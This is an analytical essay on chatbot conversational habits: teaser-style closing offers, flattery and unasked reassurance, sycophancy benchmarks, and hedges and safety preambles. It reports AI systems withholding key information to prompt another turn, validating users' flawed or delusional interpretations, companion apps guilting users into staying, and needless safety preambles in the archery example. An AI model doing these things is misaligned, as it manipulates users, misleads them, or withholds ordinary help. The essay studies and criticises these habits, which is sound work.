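"If you want, I can..." is a statement. It allows a yes but does not call for a reply, so a user who isn't interested only has to read it. PCWorld's columnist noticed ChatGPT switching to this form in early 2026 and found it much easier to skip. By Curl's patterns, the new wording is less natural at the end of a conversation than the old wording, since people used "if" when they had phoned specially to make an offer. The columnist still preferred it, so copying how people talk does not guarantee that a chatbot will be pleasant to deal with. One explanation for the preference is that the more natural wording comes from calls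 in which somebody is waiting on the line.

A teaser is defined by the information it holds back, so it can take either form. One of the new suggestions that PCWorld's columnist received began "If you want" and offered to reveal a big tax deduction that many owners of New York flats overlook. The wording is relaxed and doesn't require a reply, but a New York flat owner who ignores it goes without information that may be worth money. The user also learns from the teaser that the finished answer left out the part that matters most.

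People also make their offers sound attractive. Clayman and Heritage describe speakers stressing what the hearer will gain and playing down their own trouble, as when someone offers to "pop over". The hearer can discount this because they know what is on offer. When Gladys offers Emma her newspaper, Emma knows what a newspaper is worth to her. The user offered the tax deduction has only the chatbot's description of it and cannot judge its value without accepting.

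The columnist suspected "Jedi-level mind manipulation" but still accepted the new offers more often than not. This shows that a person can regularly accept offers they distrust, though one columnist's experience can't show how most users react. It also shows why an analyst should record an offer's grammar and content separately. Between the meal plan and the tax deduction, ChatGPT's wording became less pushy but its withholding became worse, at least until OpenAI changed the teasers on 16 March 2026. An analyst who counted only the questions at the ends of answers would have recorded an improvement.

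### Two answers about baseball

On the page announcing GPT‑5.3 Instant, OpenAI published two answers to the same question. The user asks what the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason was and why it matters for the sport's longer-term outlook. OpenAI uses the answers to show that the newer model gives more relevant answers when it uses the web. Both end with an offer that begins "If you want, I can also", though OpenAI's commentary does not mention these endings.

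The older model, GPT‑5.2 Instant, names Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which OpenAI notes was from the previous offseason. It gives four reasons why the deal matters, including that a very rich owner no longer fears the league's tax on high payrolls. Next, a section headed "The Big Picture" ends with a line about where baseball's economics are heading. The model then offers to break down whether the deal improves long-term competitive balance or "quietly undermines it".

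Although the offer is easy to skip because it contains no question, it holds back a conclusion that belonged in the answer. The user had asked what the contract means for the sport's future, and a large part of that is whether it helps or harms competitive balance, meaning how evenly matched the teams are. The answer had already said that the deal widens the gap between rich and poor teams. It needed one more sentence to say whether this was likely to make the league less even. The user now has to send another message to find out, and the word "quietly" makes that conclusion sound like a surprise.

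An offer to go deeper also assumes that the answer so far is right. Here the model had picked the wrong year, so anyone who accepted would get more analysis of the wrong signing instead of the correction they most needed. If the model was unsure of the season, it could have said which one it had assumed so that the user could correct it, as the offer about the two Rochesters does in OpenAI's Model Spec.

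GPT‑5.3 Instant names a signing from the right offseason, Kyle Tucker's four-year, $240 million contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers. The body of the answer also covers competitive balance, linking the gap between rich and poor Major League Baseball (MLB) teams to a coming labour dispute. After a "big picture" section, the model offers to explain why the offseason "felt quieter than expected", which it calls "actually an interesting signal about MLB's next phase".

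Nothing in the conversation had suggested that the offseason felt quiet, and the answer had just listed four other players who signed big deals. The offer therefore addresses a need that the user hadn't shown. If the quiet offseason really is a signal about the sport's next phase, it bears directly on the question about the longer-term outlook and should have been in the answer. If it isn't, the remark about a signal only advertises the offer, and the user can't tell which is true without accepting.

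GPT‑5.3 Instant's answer has better facts and coverage than GPT‑5.2 Instant's, but its offer is closer to a teaser. The older offer specified the exact question the model would answer, while the newer one praised the information without giving it. One pair of answers that a company chose for another purpose can't show that the newer model does this more often, and models differ widely in how often they make offers. The page also shows no reply from the user, so there is no evidence of how anyone took either offer.

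Two other endings on the same page help show what counts as a closing offer. Asked to help with the path of an arrow over a very long distance, GPT‑5.3 Instant ends by asking for the distance, the type of bow and whether the scenario is realistic or fictional. It needs at least some of this to do the calculation, so the question is not a closing offer. The same model's answer about dating in San Francisco ends with "If you want a sharper take", followed by a question about what keeps going wrong. The user's reply would help here too, but the wording implies that the model has been holding back a better answer. It could have said instead that the advice depends on details it doesn't have.

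### Help or bait

The best argument for closing offers is that people cannot ask for things they don't know about. The visitors to the MP's office learned what was possible from what the staff offered, and many patients in the surgery trial did not raise their other concerns until a doctor asked. A user who pastes in a rental contract and asks what one clause means may not realise that the chatbot could check the whole contract for unusual terms. Offering is also more considerate than doing the extra work unasked, which would bury a short answer under pages the user may not want.

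Other researchers have recommended offers as a way to keep the conversation going. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Redefining Proactivity for Information Seeking Dialogue*, see it as a shortcoming that a conversation naturally ends once the user has the information they asked for. They want answers to add a related fact or ask if the user would like to hear one. In their example, a user asks who played Mantis in *Guardians of the Galaxy 2*. After naming the actress, Pom Klementieff, the chatbot can mention that she trained at the Cours Florent drama school in Paris or ask, "Would you like to know where she received her dramatic training?"

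The question takes eleven words, one more than the answer, "She trained at the Cours Florent drama school in Paris." Asking therefore saves the user no reading and adds a turn. An offer makes sense when delivering the thing would take much longer than offering it, such as checking a whole contract, or when the user might not want it, such as the ending of a novel. Otherwise, the chatbot should state the fact if it is useful and leave it out if not.

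Lee and colleagues had crowdworkers write 1,000 answers of each kind as examples for training and testing models. They also proposed an automatic score in which a language model plays the user and software rates how positive its reply sounds. In their illustration, the simulated user responds to the question about drama training with "Wow, that's interesting! Thanks!" before the chatbot has told it anything. Unlike a real user, the simulated user also loses no time to the extra turn. A developer who optimised for this score could, without meaning to manipulate anyone, end up with a chatbot that constantly asks such questions.

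Critics who call these offers engagement bait claim that they exist to prolong use, not to help. PCWorld's columnist treats this as common knowledge. The paper by Lee and colleagues shows that some researchers do aim to prolong conversations, though they also expect users to be better informed and more satisfied as a result. It does not show why any particular product makes offers. Without knowing the motive, an analyst can still establish whether the user got something worth an extra turn and whether the answer should already have included it.

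The clearest evidence that chatbots can keep people talking against their wishes comes from companion apps, which provide simulated friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. Roughly two in five responses used an emotional tactic to delay the user, such as making them feel guilty, ignoring the goodbye or hinting at something they would miss, like a selfie they had not yet seen. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so the behaviour is avoidable.

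In follow-up experiments with 3,300 American adults, the manipulative responses produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as ordinary ones. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. The tactics also made people more likely to see the app as manipulative and to say they would stop using it. Time spent in a conversation is therefore a poor sign that the user is enjoying it.

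These figures do not transfer directly to ChatGPT or Claude used as general assistants. In the companion study, the user had said goodbye and the app did not give the expected goodbye in return. A general assistant makes its offer right after an answer, usually before the user has shown any sign of leaving, and many users leave without saying anything. Guilt also depends on a sense of relationship that someone asking about a tax form is unlikely to feel. The hint at something the user would miss is the closest parallel to a teaser, so it is reasonable to suspect that teasers also keep users talking by making them curious, without their enjoying it. Testing this would take an experiment with teasers in ordinary answers.

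### A checklist for closing offers

These questions apply to one offer at a time, with the whole conversation to hand.

1. **Did the user already ask for this?** If so, it belongs in the answer, however politely the chatbot offers it.
2. **Would giving it take about as many words as offering it?** If so, the chatbot should include it or drop it, unless the user might prefer not to know.
3. **What in the conversation points to the need?** Copy out the user's words. A shared topic is not enough.
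4. **Does the chatbot need the reply to do the task?** If so, treat the turn as a question about the task and judge whether the missing detail matters.
5. **Can the user tell what they would get?** "I can check the other clauses for unusual fees" passes. "There is one clause most tenants overlook" fails.
6. **Does the wording call for a reply?** Record this separately from what the offer contains.
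7. **How many offers has this user already ignored or refused?** Include offers on other subjects.
8. **What did the user do next?** Record an acceptance, a refusal, a complaint or no response. If they accepted, check whether what they received was worth the extra turn.

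## Diagnosing praise and unasked reassurance

Praise and unasked reassurance are judgements about the user, for example that they asked a clever question or that nothing is wrong with them. Conversation analysts use the term "assessment" for a turn that judges someone or something. People are careful about who assesses what, and when, which helps explain why a chatbot's kind remark can irritate or insult them.

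### Why compliments are awkward

In a recording that Pillet-Shore analyses, someone tells Jason that he is "lookin sharp". Jason says "well", thanks the speaker and laughs. The conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz explained in 1978 why people respond to compliments so carefully. A compliment offers approval, which the recipient should accept, and makes a claim, which the recipient should agree with. But people also avoid praising themselves, and Jason would be praising himself if he agreed that he looks sharp. By thanking the speaker, he accepts the compliment without saying he agrees.

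A compliment can praise someone without mentioning them. Pillet-Shore found that when teachers tell parents their child is doing well, the parents treat this as praise of themselves and avoid agreeing by laughing, making a small acknowledging noise or staying silent. In the same way, praising a question also praises whoever asked it.

Users rarely need to reply to a chatbot's praise, because the answer follows in the same message. This spares them Jason's problem, but it also means that their next message gives the analyst little evidence about the praise.

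TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn't just hyping you up* describes mixed reactions to the ChatGPT update of April 2025. Users complained that ChatGPT answered basic messages with "You're doing an amazing job!", but one said the praise made it feel like a "bestie". Alan Bekker, who runs a company that makes conversational AI, told TechRadar that people who don't realise everyone gets the same praise may believe the chatbot cares about them. A compliment from a person usually shows that they have noticed something, and users who enjoy a chatbot's praise may be reading it the same way.

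### "Great question" as a grade

In the 1970s, the sociologist Hugh Mehan recorded lessons in an American primary school and found a recurring pattern in which the teacher asks a question, a pupil answers, and the teacher evaluates the answer. In his example, Denise is asked the time and says that it is half past two. Someone who needed to know would thank her, but a teacher who replies "very good, Denise" shows that they already knew the time and were testing her.

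"Great question" is also an evaluation, though of a question instead of an answer. The user wanted to find something out, and the chatbot grades the request before dealing with it. "You're on the right track!", another of TechRadar's examples, sounds even more like a teacher, because it implies that the chatbot knows where the user ought to end up.

A teacher's job includes the right to evaluate, but elsewhere people have to show that they are in a position to judge. John Heritage and Geoffrey Raymond (2005) found that in ordinary conversation, whoever gives the first assessment implies that they have more right to judge. Speakers who know less tend to soften a first assessment. For example, someone praising a friend's grandchildren may add "aren't they?" because the friend knows them better.

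A chatbot may well be able to judge some things about a question, such as whether specialists still argue about it. It is much less able to judge whether the question was a good one for this user to ask, since that depends on what the user already knew and was trying to do. Yet chatbots usually say "great question" without qualifying it or giving a reason.

People say "good question" to each other without causing offence. Often they are admitting that they have no ready answer, which flatters the asker and makes the speaker look less knowledgeable. The phrase loses that meaning when a confident answer follows immediately. Users can also ask for an assessment, for example by pasting in a draft research question and asking if it is any good. Praise is then part of the answer, and the only issue is whether the draft deserves it.

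### How comfort can imply a fault

Pomerantz's later work, from 1984, is about how people respond to assessments. Agreement is normally the preferred response, but after self-criticism, disagreement is preferred. In one recording in Pillet-Shore's review, a woman says she never was a great bridge player. Her friend, who would have insulted her by agreeing, replies, "I think you've always been real good".

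The friend's reassurance works because it comes second, after the player has criticised herself. Unasked reassurance has the same form but nothing to respond to, and the user is left to work out why the chatbot said it:

1. The chatbot denies a fault, as in "you're not broken".
2. People seldom deny something unless somebody has said it or might think it. Nobody walks up to a colleague and announces that the colleague doesn't smell.
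3. The user never said that they were broken, so the idea must have come from somewhere else.
4. Either the question made the user look broken, or it made them look like someone who worries about being broken.

Both conclusions are unflattering, and the user can't easily object, because the chatbot has only told them they are fine. This makes the comfort sound like negging, whether or not anyone intended it.

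The problem is worse because, as Pillet-Shore finds, people tend to let whoever is responsible for a fault mention it first. Once a host remarks that the main course is overcooked, the guests are free to be kind about it. But if a guest began with "this isn't overcooked at all", that would raise the subject and make the host wonder whether it was.

If this account is right, users should accept a denial that answers something they said, but find it less acceptable each time the chatbot repeats it. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Overcorrection in v5.2 is abusive*, fits this prediction. The user had told ChatGPT about doctors who blamed a physical problem on mental illness, and ChatGPT began saying "you're not crazy". That made some sense as a response to the story, but ChatGPT kept saying it in similar conversations, and the user concluded that the repetition implied "you are crazy".

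When the user asked ChatGPT to drop the phrase, it reportedly promised never to mention their mental state again. This also hurt the user, who liked discussing their feelings when a topic was difficult and had objected only to one sentence. The post is a single angry account without transcripts, but it shows that a user can want warmth and still resent having a fault denied. A developer who responded to such complaints by removing all talk of feelings would make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

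### Where comfort belongs in talk about troubles

Jefferson (1988), in *On the sequential organization of troubles talk in ordinary conversation*, looked for an order in recorded conversations about people's troubles, including health, money, failed exams and a house fire. In a full sequence, one person announces a trouble, the other shows they are ready to listen, the first explains what happened, and the other sympathises. Optimistic remarks such as "it'll be all right" come late and help them leave the subject. Many of the conversations followed this sequence only in part, and Jefferson called it "vaguely orderly".

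A chatbot that offers comfort in the first line of its answer does so before the user has described a problem, so it has to guess what the problem is. If it guesses wrong, it implies that the user has a problem they don't have. Early comfort can also discourage someone who does want to talk, because people often use an optimistic remark to close a topic.

Jefferson and John Lee described how people telling someone about a trouble often reject advice, because it treats them as having a problem to fix when they wanted a listener. Many chatbot users do want a problem fixed, and a chatbot that offers sympathy first treats them as if they came to be heard.

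### Two answers about dating

In the dating example on OpenAI's GPT‑5.3 Instant page, the user writes, "why can't i find love in san francisco". With "can't find", the user reports a difficulty, so a brief acknowledgement would be reasonable. With "why", the user asks for an explanation, and by naming the city, suggests where it might lie. The user expresses no self-criticism.

GPT‑5.2 Instant starts with "First of all", which puts comfort before the explanation, and then says "you're not broken, and it's not just you". "You're not broken" denies a serious defect that nobody had mentioned. "It's not just you" probably means that other people have the same trouble, but "just" could also imply that the user is part of the cause.

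After five headings about the city, the model lists things the user may be doing, such as repeatedly attracting emotionally unavailable people. It adds that none of them "mean you're unlovable", another fault the user had not raised. It then asks a "brutally honest question", whether the user is surrounded by people who aren't suited to the kind of love they want, which is a compliment presented as hard truth. The model closes by offering to "diagnose this properly instead of just blaming the city", although most of its answer blames the city.

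GPT‑5.3 Instant's opening sentence still includes some reassurance, "not usually because there's something wrong with them". This is gentler because it is about people in general, and the user can decide whether it applies. It still introduces the idea that something might be wrong, and "usually" allows for exceptions.

The later parts of the answer are more personal. One heading says that dating there is harder for "high-quality people", and the next is "You might not be the problem". This is less comforting than "You're not broken", the line OpenAI removed, because "might not" leaves open whether the user is at fault. Near the end, under "Honest answer", the model lists some likely causes and adds "Not a personal failure".

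Each answer includes three denials of a fault. In the older model's answer, the denied faults are that the user is broken, that it is just them and that they are unlovable. In the newer model's answer, they are that something is usually wrong with people like the user, that the user is necessarily the problem and that they have failed. A search for "you're not broken" would suggest that the habit had gone, but a count of denied faults would show no change. The newer opening is still an improvement, because users expect the answer to begin in the first line.

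GPT‑5.3 Instant also refers to "how you talk about relationships" and says that the user is moving to New York soon. Nothing else in the published exchange mentions either. The model may have had access to earlier conversations in which the user expressed self-doubt, which would give some of the comfort a basis, or it may have invented both details. An analyst can't tell which without seeing any earlier conversations, so anyone studying reassurance needs to know what a chatbot has stored about the user as well as what the user has just typed.

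OpenAI says GPT‑5.2 Instant could make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". By that standard, the newer answer needed more editing. It could have left out all three denials and opened with its point that many residents expect to leave within a few years and hesitate to commit.

### Praise, validation and agreement

People use "sycophancy" for several moves that need different corrections. Suppose a user writes that their brother never repaid a loan, that they feel hurt, and that he obviously never meant to pay. They ask whether to raise it at their mother's birthday party. A chatbot could respond favourably in four ways:

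- **Praise of the person:** "You're clearly a very generous sibling." One loan is thin evidence for a judgement of character.
- **Praise of the question:** "It's really thoughtful of you to ask." This grades the user for asking and doesn't help them decide.
- **Validation of feelings:** "It hurts when family lets you down." The user said that they were hurt, so the chatbot is responding to something they told it.
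- **Agreement with a claim:** "He never intended to pay you back." The chatbot has no way of knowing this, and the user may act on it.

It can be right to validate a user's feelings but wrong to agree with their interpretation of events, and a chatbot can easily do both at once. Telling a user who is angry at their brother "You have every right to be angry" acknowledges the feeling but also suggests that the brother did something to deserve it. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' well-being, describes this problem in reports of people whose beliefs became delusional during long conversations. The users had voiced fear or uncertainty, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation of events without suggesting ordinary explanations. Relatives who read the conversations thought that even normal supportive language had become part of the user's evidence for those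 beliefs.

Unasked reassurance differs from all four because it responds to a feeling or fault that the user never mentioned. A chatbot that told this user "you're not being petty" would give them another worry.

### How ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would abandon a correct answer to agree with the user, but requests for advice often have no correct answer. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore measure what they call social sycophancy, the excessive preservation of the user's face. Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A model can preserve it by affirming the user or by avoiding anything that would challenge them.

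The main comparison uses 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had also answered. GPT‑4o labels every answer, from models and people alike, as showing or not showing each of three kinds of sycophancy. Averaged over 11 models, the results were:

| Kind of sycophancy | What counts | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Affirming the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
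| Indirectness | Hedging or vague suggestions in place of clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepting a premise that may be flawed | 88% | 60% |

A model's score for a behavior is the average, over all requests, of its label (1 or 0) minus the human answer's label. A score of zero means the model shows the behavior as often as people do. The average score for validation was 0.50. To check the labels, three experts marked 150 examples of each kind, and GPT‑4o's labels matched the majority verdict at least 83% of the time.

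The gap was just as wide on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer at fault in every post, yet the models validated the writer 50 percentage points more often than people did. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception and validated writers about as often as the human commenters did, so the excess validation is avoidable.

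The fourth kind, moral sycophancy, means taking the user's side whichever side that is. To measure it, the researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers had been in the right and had GPT‑4o rewrite each from the other party's point of view. On average, the models told both parties they were not at fault in 48% of the pairs. Rates ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B. This test needs no human baseline, because clearing both parties is inconsistent whatever moral views one holds.

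Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but the effect was still substantial.

The validation score comes closest to measuring unasked reassurance. In one example, a married woman with a baby asks how to be more confident when making new friends. A human suggests a group for mothers and babies. The reply from DeepSeek's model begins, "First of all, I want to validate what you're feeling", and calls her feelings completely normal. This opening closely resembles the one OpenAI later criticised in GPT‑5.2 Instant. But Cheng and colleagues note that affirmation may be helpful in this case, and their score can't distinguish welcome from misplaced validation. The human rate of 22% is useful for comparison but not as a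 target, because strangers answering a post online may be brisker than the person asking would like.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that better detectors cannot solve this problem, because somebody first has to decide when ordinary kindness becomes sycophancy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide. They criticise ELEPHANT for counting warmth as sycophancy even when the situation calls for warmth, and they score the two separately. One score measures whether the model's judgements, praise and advice follow the evidence. The other measures whether the model acknowledges what the user shared without exaggerating it or inventing feelings.

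They tested eight recent models in 500 conversations with a simulated user, with five messages from each side. Sycophancy failure rates in the relevant conversations ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT‑6 Astra at 27.4%. On average, 16% of these conversations contained praise, criticism or blame out of proportion to the facts. Nearly all the failures the judge cited came after the model's first reply, so tests of single answers would miss most of them. Seven models failed to acknowledge the user properly in at most 5.5% of the conversations testing this, but Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic, failed in 26.4%.

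The two scores can also move in opposite directions. When the researchers instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. But its failures of acknowledgement rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, an increase that a test treating all warmth as sycophancy would have missed.

The FIGS percentages are better for comparing models than for estimating how often ordinary users encounter the problem. The researchers wrote two candidate scenarios for each slot and favoured those in which a DeepSeek model failed. The simulated users also tend to press for a favourable answer or share something personal. Neither benchmark isolates cases in which someone asks a plain question and gets comfort anyway.

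### When a distressed user needs comfort

People in distress often ask practical questions without saying how they feel, so a chatbot that waits for an explicit statement will miss some of them. Failing to notice that a user is suicidal is far worse than annoying one who is fine. Much of the caution in current chatbots rests on this reasoning, including OpenAI's work in October 2025 to train ChatGPT to respond better to distress. Many users also value the comfort. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about ChatGPT's sycophancy in 9.96% of online discussions of it and serious concern in 9.46%. Some users defended validation as an established psychotherapy technique.

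These are good reasons for a chatbot to look out for distress, but they don't justify denying faults. "That sounds exhausting" acknowledges a hard situation without suggesting that anything is wrong with the person in it. If the chatbot can't tell whether someone is distressed, it can answer their question and ask how they are.

Models also seem inclined to assume that users need comfort. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe what the writers of various messages probably wanted. When the messages asked for advice or described personal conflict, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". The researchers could also change how sycophantic the answers were by adjusting the parts of a model's internal activity that corresponded to these guesses, which is evidence that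 the guesses help cause sycophancy.

The link between a model's guess that a user wants emotional support and how much its answer validates them may be weaker than it first appeared. Cheng and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.62, but *Social Priors* (2026) repeated the procedure on 300 requests for advice and found a correlation of 0.31 in an unmodified model. Cheng and colleagues also found that people asking the same question expect more objective information from an AI than from another person. A chatbot that comforts people as often as a friend would is therefore likely to do it too often.

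What the user has written is the best guide to what kind of comfort is in place:

| The user writes | What this calls for | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| "How many hours do people in their forties usually sleep?" | The answer | Any comfort |
| "Why can't I find love in San Francisco?" | The answer, perhaps after a few words about how frustrating dating can be | "You're not broken" |
| "Is it normal to forget names at 45?" | Reassurance, because the user asked for it, as strong as the evidence allows | "You're not losing your mind" |
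| "My dad died in March and I can't sleep. What helps?" | A sentence of condolence, then the answer | Telling them they aren't weak, or repeating the condolence in every later answer |
| "I keep getting dumped. I think I'm the problem." | A response to that fear, based on what happened | Ruling it out before hearing what happened |

The last case is the hardest, because the user has criticised themselves and conversational convention now favours disagreeing. The bridge player's friend could say that she had always been good, and it mattered little whether this was true. But a user who has treated several partners badly may need to hear that they were at fault, in which case disagreeing automatically would be sycophantic. The chatbot can often reject the sweeping judgement and accept the specific one. If a parent writes that they screamed at their child and are a terrible parent, the chatbot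 can say that one bad evening doesn't make them a terrible parent, and also that they should apologise to the child.

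## Diagnosing hedges, caveats and warnings

Some hedges and warnings tell the user something important, so removing them is riskier than removing unearned compliments, which add nothing to an answer's accuracy. Users who complain about "disclaimers" don't separate the important ones from the uninformative ones, so the analyst has to do that before a developer removes any.

### Four things that look alike

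Take again the user who asks whether they can freeze cooked rice. A chatbot could qualify its "yes" in four ways:

| Kind | Example | What changes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge that reports real uncertainty | "It should keep its texture for a month or two, though this varies with the rice." | What the user should believe: they would take a rough figure for an exact one |
| Caveat the user needs | "Cool it within an hour, because bacteria can multiply in warm rice." | What the user should do: they might leave the pan out overnight |
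| Defensive disclaimer | "I'm not a food-safety professional, so please consult one." | Nothing: the user knows that they are talking to a chatbot |
| Moral or safety preamble | "Food safety is a serious matter, so I'll keep to responsible guidance." | Nothing about rice: only the hint that the question was risky disappears |

The test of a hedge, caveat or warning is whether deleting it would change what a sensible user should believe or do. The result depends on the conversation. A caveat about bacteria in leftover rice, for example, is redundant if the user has already said that they cooled the rice within the hour. Wording alone is a poor guide. "See a doctor" is usually a defensive disclaimer in an answer about a mild cold, but "see a doctor if the cough lasts more than three weeks" is a caveat, because it tells the user when to act.

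A model can hedge a claim that is no more likely to be wrong than its other claims. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 expressions such as "I think it's" and "I'm sure it's" to questions, and found that models' accuracy varied by more than 80% depending on the expression. In a popular set of training text, uncertain wording tended to accompany answers on question-and-answer websites, while confident wording tended to accompany questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating how people use these expressions, not reflecting real uncertainty. An analyst can check this by comparing a model's hedged and unhedged claims with the facts. If the hedged claims are wrong no more often, the hedges give users no reason to doubt those claims.

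### How a preamble turns a question into a suspicious one

People usually answer a plain question straight away. When an answer takes the dispreferred form, delayed, softened and explained like Ann's refusal of Bella's coffee, the hearer expects bad news. If the answer turns out to be yes, the hearer may conclude that something was wrong with the question.

Suppose a customer in a hardware shop asks for ten metres of rope. Before fetching it, the assistant says the shop can help with rope for lawful household purposes and warns that rope can be dangerous. The customer learns that the assistant has considered what else he might do with it. Like the user told "you're not broken", he can't easily object, and saying that he doesn't plan to hurt anyone would make him sound worse.

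A chatbot's preamble puts a user in the same position. A paragraph before the answer delays it, as a hesitant pause does in speech. A preamble suits a real refusal, because the user needs to know what the chatbot won't do and why, but it is insulting when the chatbot then answers anyway.

### The archery question

The user in OpenAI's archery example asks for help with trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". The message mentions no target, and "scenario" suggests an exercise or a story. Both models say yes, but they qualify their answers differently:

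| What the answer tells the user | Model | What changes without it |
|---|---|---|
| It can't help anyone hit a real target at long range | GPT‑5.2 Instant | Very little, because the formulas that follow also work for a real bow |
| Its help must be "safe, non-actionable" | GPT‑5.2 Instant | Nothing about arrows |
| The simple formula becomes very wrong at long distances because of air resistance | GPT‑5.2 Instant | The user might trust a range that no such arrow could reach |
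| It needs to know whether this is for a story, for learning or for real archery | GPT‑5.2 Instant | Very little, because it promises "a safe version" either way |
| Air resistance typically limits real arrows to 200–350 metres | GPT‑5.3 Instant | The user might overestimate the range by two to four times |

In its opening list, GPT‑5.2 Instant limits itself to fictional numbers or numbers unconnected with a real bow, but it later asks for the arrow's initial speed "or a made-up one", so a real speed is acceptable. It also gives the standard range formula, *R* = *v*² sin(2*θ*)/*g*, where *v* is the launch speed, *θ* the launch angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The preamble therefore withholds almost no information from someone with bad intentions, who could also just say that the calculation was for a game.

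There is a reasonable case for caution here, since arrows can kill and a company would deserve blame if its chatbot helped someone shoot a person. But the caution should be based on something in the request, such as a mention of a victim, and this user asked only about trajectories.

GPT‑5.3 Instant's answer lists the details it needs and works through an example. An arrow leaving the bow at 91 metres per second goes furthest at 45 degrees, where the formula gives 91²/9.81, or about 845 metres. The answer then adds the caveat that real arrows fall far short of this, reaching 200–350 metres. The older answer also had a caveat about air resistance, but the newer one is more useful because it gives a figure. It could still have used a hedge, since it doesn't specify which bows and arrows that range covers.

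In its comment on the example, OpenAI criticises the older model's preamble and praises the newer one for getting "right into the response", but doesn't mention air resistance. A developer who concluded that answers need fewer caveats, and rewarded a model for leaving them out, could easily lose the caveat about air resistance, which is the most valuable sentence in either answer.

### Advice nobody asked for

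A true and important caveat can still annoy a user who already knows it. The classic study of this problem, Heritage and Sefi's *Dilemmas of advice* (1992), analysed recordings of first-time mothers talking with health visitors, British nurses who visit families with new babies at home. The mothers asked for advice only seven times, or in 10% of the advice sequences (Ranzani, 2024, *"Doing being a good parent" in the pediatric clinic*). The health visitors volunteered the rest, most often without first establishing that the mother had a problem.

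Advice treats the adviser as knowing more than the hearer. To a new mother, it can imply that she doesn't know how to look after her baby. Heritage and Sefi thought that mothers rarely asked health visitors for advice because they feared being judged incompetent. Those who did ask mostly proposed an answer for the health visitor to confirm, which showed that they already knew something.

The mothers responded to advice in three main ways:

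- **Accepting it as news.** They said "oh" or "right", or repeated part of the advice. This happened mostly when they had asked for it.
- **Acknowledging it without accepting it.** They said only "mm" or "yeah".
- **Claiming to know already.** They said something like "I know".

Heritage and Sefi treat the second response, "yeah", as passive resistance, although it looks like agreement. A chatbot user's "ok" after a warning is just as ambiguous. "I know" is much clearer evidence that the warning was redundant. Some users say it in advance, as in "I know I should ask a vet, but how much chocolate is dangerous for a dog?" An analyst looking for unwanted caveats should search for "I know" both before and after the caveat.

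Parents aren't always so reluctant to ask for advice. Ranzani recorded 23 routine check-ups with Italian paediatricians and found that parents had requested 54% of the 145 instances of advice. They still tended to show what they already knew when they asked. Ranzani suggests that the culture may have changed since the British study, but the settings also differ, because these parents were seeing a doctor at a clinic. Chatbot users are more like the Italian parents because they begin by asking for something, although someone who asks how to grill chicken hasn't asked for advice on kitchen hygiene.

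Interviews with parents suggest that unneeded advice can feel insulting. In *The other side of the story*, a study of mothers' views of safety advice, one mother said of a health visitor who told her to throw away a baby walker, "she said it like we were stupid". The mother already knew not to use it upstairs or near an ironing board. Parents in *Giving offspring a healthy start* reported many good experiences of health advice during pregnancy and early parenthood, but found some of it "preachy", the word OpenAI uses for some of GPT‑5.2 Instant's responses.

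Such advice could make the parents want to hide their concerns. The same reaction would be dangerous with a chatbot. A user who expects a lecture about alcohol may not mention that they have been drinking when they ask whether they can take a painkiller.

A chatbot can't leave out everything that most users know, because the few who don't may be the ones in danger. One solution is to ask questions before advising, as some health visitors did with mothers. They began with a general question, followed up any sign of a problem and then fitted their advice to the mother's answers. This takes several turns, so it suits a question about a worrying symptom better than a request for a recipe.

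Another solution is to make the caveat conditional. Kinnell and Maynard, who studied HIV counselling in the 1990s, found counsellors describing what they would recommend to people in a certain situation and letting clients decide whether it applied to them. A chatbot can likewise write "If you take blood thinners, check with a pharmacist before using ibuprofen". Users who don't take them can move on without feeling judged. But some people won't realise that the condition applies to them, for example because they don't know their tablets are blood thinners. Where a mistake could be serious, the chatbot should name common blood thinners or ask what the user takes.

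### Overconfident and overcautious at once

GPT‑5.2 Instant added warnings to its answer to the archery question but named a signing from the wrong baseball offseason without any hedge. One model can have both faults because a safety preamble depends on what the request resembles, while a useful hedge depends on how likely a claim is to be wrong. A model may therefore become more cautious about anything that looks like a weapon and still get the baseball season wrong without hedging.

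Rater preferences can also discourage hedges directly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a publicly available reward model with questions about capital cities. The model saw only the beginnings of answers, so its scores reflected wording rather than accuracy. Plain openings such as "It's" averaged 4.03, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to avoid hedging whether or not it knew the answer.

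The comparisons used to train the reward model showed the same bias, though it was much weaker. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Confident expressions were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters disliked uncertainty rather than liked confidence.

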